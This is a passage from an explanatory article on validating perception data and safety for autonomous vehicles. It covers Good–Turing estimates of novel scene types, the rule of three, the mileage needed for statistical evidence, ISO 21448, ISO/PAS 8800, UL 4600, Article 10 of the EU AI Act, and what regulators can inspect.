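This works because the next scene on the road is in almost the same position as a scene picked at random from the 10,000 and compared with the other 9,999. The picked scene's type will be missing from the others only if that scene was the sole example, which is true of 150 scenes. The next scene's chance of being a new type is therefore also about 150 in 10,000.

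The same count would distinguish Koopman's two cases. Both companies meet about 1,000 surprises. With 100 types, hardly any type appears only once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be of a type already seen. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the surprises are the only one of their type, and the next has a 99% chance of being a new type. A company can therefore get some evidence about whether its own surprises have a heavy tail, if it can decide which ones are of the same type.

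The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent. If engineers take ten successive frames from each of 1,000 encounters and count them as 10,000 scenes, every type appears at least ten times. The estimated chance of a new type then falls to zero, even though the cars have had no more encounters.

The scenes must also come from the real operating domain, in the proportions found there. A training set usually fails this test because engineers have searched for rare scenes or added examples to fill gaps, so they need a separate random sample of driving. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) argue in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that only customers' cars can provide some of the necessary data, and propose that the cars send back compact descriptions of each drive.

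Such a sample also lets developers check the training data directly. If 300 of 10,000 randomly sampled scenes are of types that aren't in the training data, the data miss about 3% of driving. But a sample from Phoenix in May doesn't show what the cars would encounter in Oslo in January.

### What counts as a type?

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide scenes into types, and it isn't useful at either extreme. If the only types are "day" and "night", neither will appear just once in 10,000 scenes, so the estimate is zero. If a type includes the exact position of every car, all 10,000 scenes are unique and the estimate is 100%.

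Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted 1,533 short recordings of two people by activity, which gave 14 types. Adding sensor tilt produced 44 types, and adding movement intensity produced 78. Each step increased the share of recordings in thinly covered types. With a still finer division, about 95% of the wearable data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found about the same percentage in records of 275 hospital admissions.

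Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the method works across fields. It is weak evidence, because they chose the divisions, and dividing any dataset finely enough pushes the figure towards 100%. They also calculated the 95% directly from the frequencies in the data, not with a Good–Turing estimate. Those frequencies give every unseen type a probability of zero, so the figure measures how thinly the data cover the types already seen. In one of the wearable datasets, successive recordings overlapped by half, so they were not independent.

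It makes sense to separate driving scenes into different types when the difference affects what the car should do or how well its perception works. Engineers should choose the types before they count, and it would help to report the estimate for several levels of detail. Giving a range of 0.5% to 4% would be more honest than giving a single figure that depends on one person's list.

A detector doesn't always fail on a new type of scene. If 1.5% of scenes are of new types and the detector fails in 40% of those, new types account for failures in 0.6% of all scenes. The detector may also fail in familiar scenes, as the network did with many of the rotated digits. Engineers therefore need to count failures as well as types.

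### What does a run without failures prove?

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

If a system handles 10,000 random scenes without a failure, this suggests that its failure rate is below 0.03%. A car that meets 1,000 such scenes a day could still fail about every three days.

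Deaths are so rare that measuring how often they happen takes far longer tests. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) uses the 2016 American average of one death per 85 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe, a company would have to drive 255 million miles without a death. With one death, it would need 403 million miles, and with two, 535 million. A New York taxi drives about 70,000 miles a year, according to *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016). At that rate, a hundred test cars would take about 36 years to cover 255 million miles.

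A large commercial fleet can cover the distance much sooner. Waymo's fleet had passed 200 million miles by August 2026, but it drove them on many versions of its software. The rule assumes a constant failure rate, and Koopman and colleagues argue that a company generally shouldn't count miles driven before its last safety-relevant change.

The rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software. A blizzard or a night of Halloween costumes can expose a whole fleet to the same unfamiliar scenes. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on one day, and those failures were hardly independent.

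Despite these problems, the rule has an advantage over any checklist because it counts failures in situations that nobody listed. A random sample of driving includes those situations in proportion to how common they are.

### What the standards and the law require

Three technical documents and one law address different parts of the problem. The technical documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

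| Document | Machines covered | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles | The remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles with AI | The data meet requirements derived from the vehicle's safety needs |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Autonomous products | Evidence supports a complete safety argument, before and during use |
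| Article 10 of the EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk AI, but not road vehicles directly | The data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as an emergency braking system mistaking a road sign for a vehicle ahead (ISO, 2022). The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. As Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, a company must show with "sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets its acceptance criterion. Before releasing the cars, it must also plan how to monitor them on the road.

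The criterion might be one accident per X kilometres, and the test target might be Y hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO does not specify X or Y. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. The rule of three could help a company set Y, but Koopman and Wagner warn that finding enough unknown hazards could be too expensive if their distribution has a heavy tail.

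ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in series-production vehicles and is already due for revision. It divides work on a dataset into stages, from safety analysis and requirements to verification, validation and maintenance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that engineers derive the dataset requirements from the safety requirements. For instance, if a car must detect pedestrians at night from 60 metres, engineers might require the dataset to include a minimum number of separate night-time encounters at that distance.

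Abbaspour and colleagues consider the existing standards too general. They propose linking each safety requirement to a measurable target for the dataset and to evidence that the dataset meets it. An inspector could then trace the number of night-time encounters back to a safety requirement, although someone would still have to justify that number.

UL 4600 centres on a safety case. Koopman's *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and environment. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard also requires companies to use field data to handle unforeseen events. They must track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the safety case's claims while the machines are in use. For example, a company could claim that fewer than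 1% of scenes are of new types, and check this by recalculating the Good–Turing estimate every month.

### Which machines does Article 10 cover?

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for gaps and harmful biases, and consider where and in what setting the system will be used. A company that trains a machine in California and sells it in Norway therefore has to consider whether the data fit Norway. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative".

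Article 10 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. In the 2024 text, these included AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, if an outside body had to assess the product. Those products included machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices, so Article 10 could cover a surgical robot. Whether it covers factory robots also depends on amendments the EU adopted in 2026.

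Cars, lorries, tractors, trains and aircraft, including some drones, were on a separate list, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly. But the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under the laws for approving such vehicles. A robotaxi company may therefore face similar requirements later under vehicle law.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which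 could matter for audits that compare miss rates by skin tone.

### Crash records or evidence about data?

A crash record, like a count of failures in random scenes, includes situations that nobody listed. It also measures the whole machine. If lidar stops a car from hitting an animal that its camera mislabelled, the gap in the camera's training data did no harm on that occasion. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman describes the industry's argument from crash records. The industry says its cars have fewer severe crashes than human drivers, so some supporters see a moral duty to deploy them.

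Koopman replies that a net reduction in harm is only a starting point. An average can hide a greater danger to some people. For instance, a fleet could have fewer crashes overall but hit more children. Koopman and Widen argue that companies must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares the situation with drug trials, in which a company cannot excuse deaths by pointing out that some patients would have died of cancer anyway.

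Crash statistics are also open to dispute. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman points out that software updates and changes on the road can make past results irrelevant, that the human crash rate varies greatly, and that companies have an incentive to select favourable figures. Supporters of outcome-based assessment can use injuries or minor crashes, which are common enough to give results much sooner than deaths. If the human rate is one injury per million miles, about three million miles without an injury would show that a self-driving car's rate is at least as low. But this would not show that its death rate is also as low, because self-driving cars may have a different mix of minor and serious crashes from human drivers.

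The main advantage of examining data and process is that inspectors can find a problem before anyone gets hurt. A dataset with only two dark frames in a thousand is inadequate for testing a car at night. Unlike a crash rate, such a finding also suggests a remedy.

Good records don't guarantee good perception. A company could write a narrow list of situations, cover all of them and still sell a car that fails on the road. Rules without numerical thresholds make this easier, while fixed thresholds could encourage companies to collect whatever is easiest to count. The best safeguard is to test the trained model on data that the company did not choose.

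Koopman and Wagner want to combine testing, rigorous engineering, feedback from the road and a strong safety culture. Only large-scale use can provide enough data for high confidence, but a company needs some confidence before it launches. They would allow a launch when the evidence a company can practicably gather supports a reasonable expectation of safety, and then require the company to investigate near misses without waiting for crashes. The public would bear some of the uncertainty in the meantime. Safety culture is also harder to inspect than a test result.

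Once a fleet has driven far enough in one city, its crash record there should count for more than a description of its training data. Before the fleet moves to a city with different weather and vehicles, that record is a poor guide, and comparing the training data with a random sample of driving in the new city is more informative.

### What regulators can inspect

After a crash, investigators can examine sensor recordings and software logs, as they did in Tempe. Recall filings are less useful for questions about training data, since none of the six Cruise and Waymo filings discussed earlier describes it.

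A company that follows the ISO documents should have more written evidence. ISO 21448 calls for written validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and a written evaluation of the remaining risk. According to ISO, work under ISO/PAS 8800 also produces documents on data. A regulator can read these if it has the legal power to demand them, but the public usually can't.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act goes further by giving authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data when their work requires it. This could eventually help them investigate a surgical robot, but the provision does not apply directly to cars.

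Access to a million images is of little use without a way to check them. An inspector would need a definition of each type, the date and place of each recording, the number of separate encounters of each type, and test results for each condition. The inspector would also need the label error rate found in a random check and a record of which software version drove which miles.

The inspector could then check the training data against an independent sample. Suppose people label 400 random, separate scenes from the roads where a company wants to operate, using types chosen in advance. If every type in that sample also appears in the training data, then by the rule of three, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 3 / 400, or 0.75%, of driving on those roads involves types missing from the training data.
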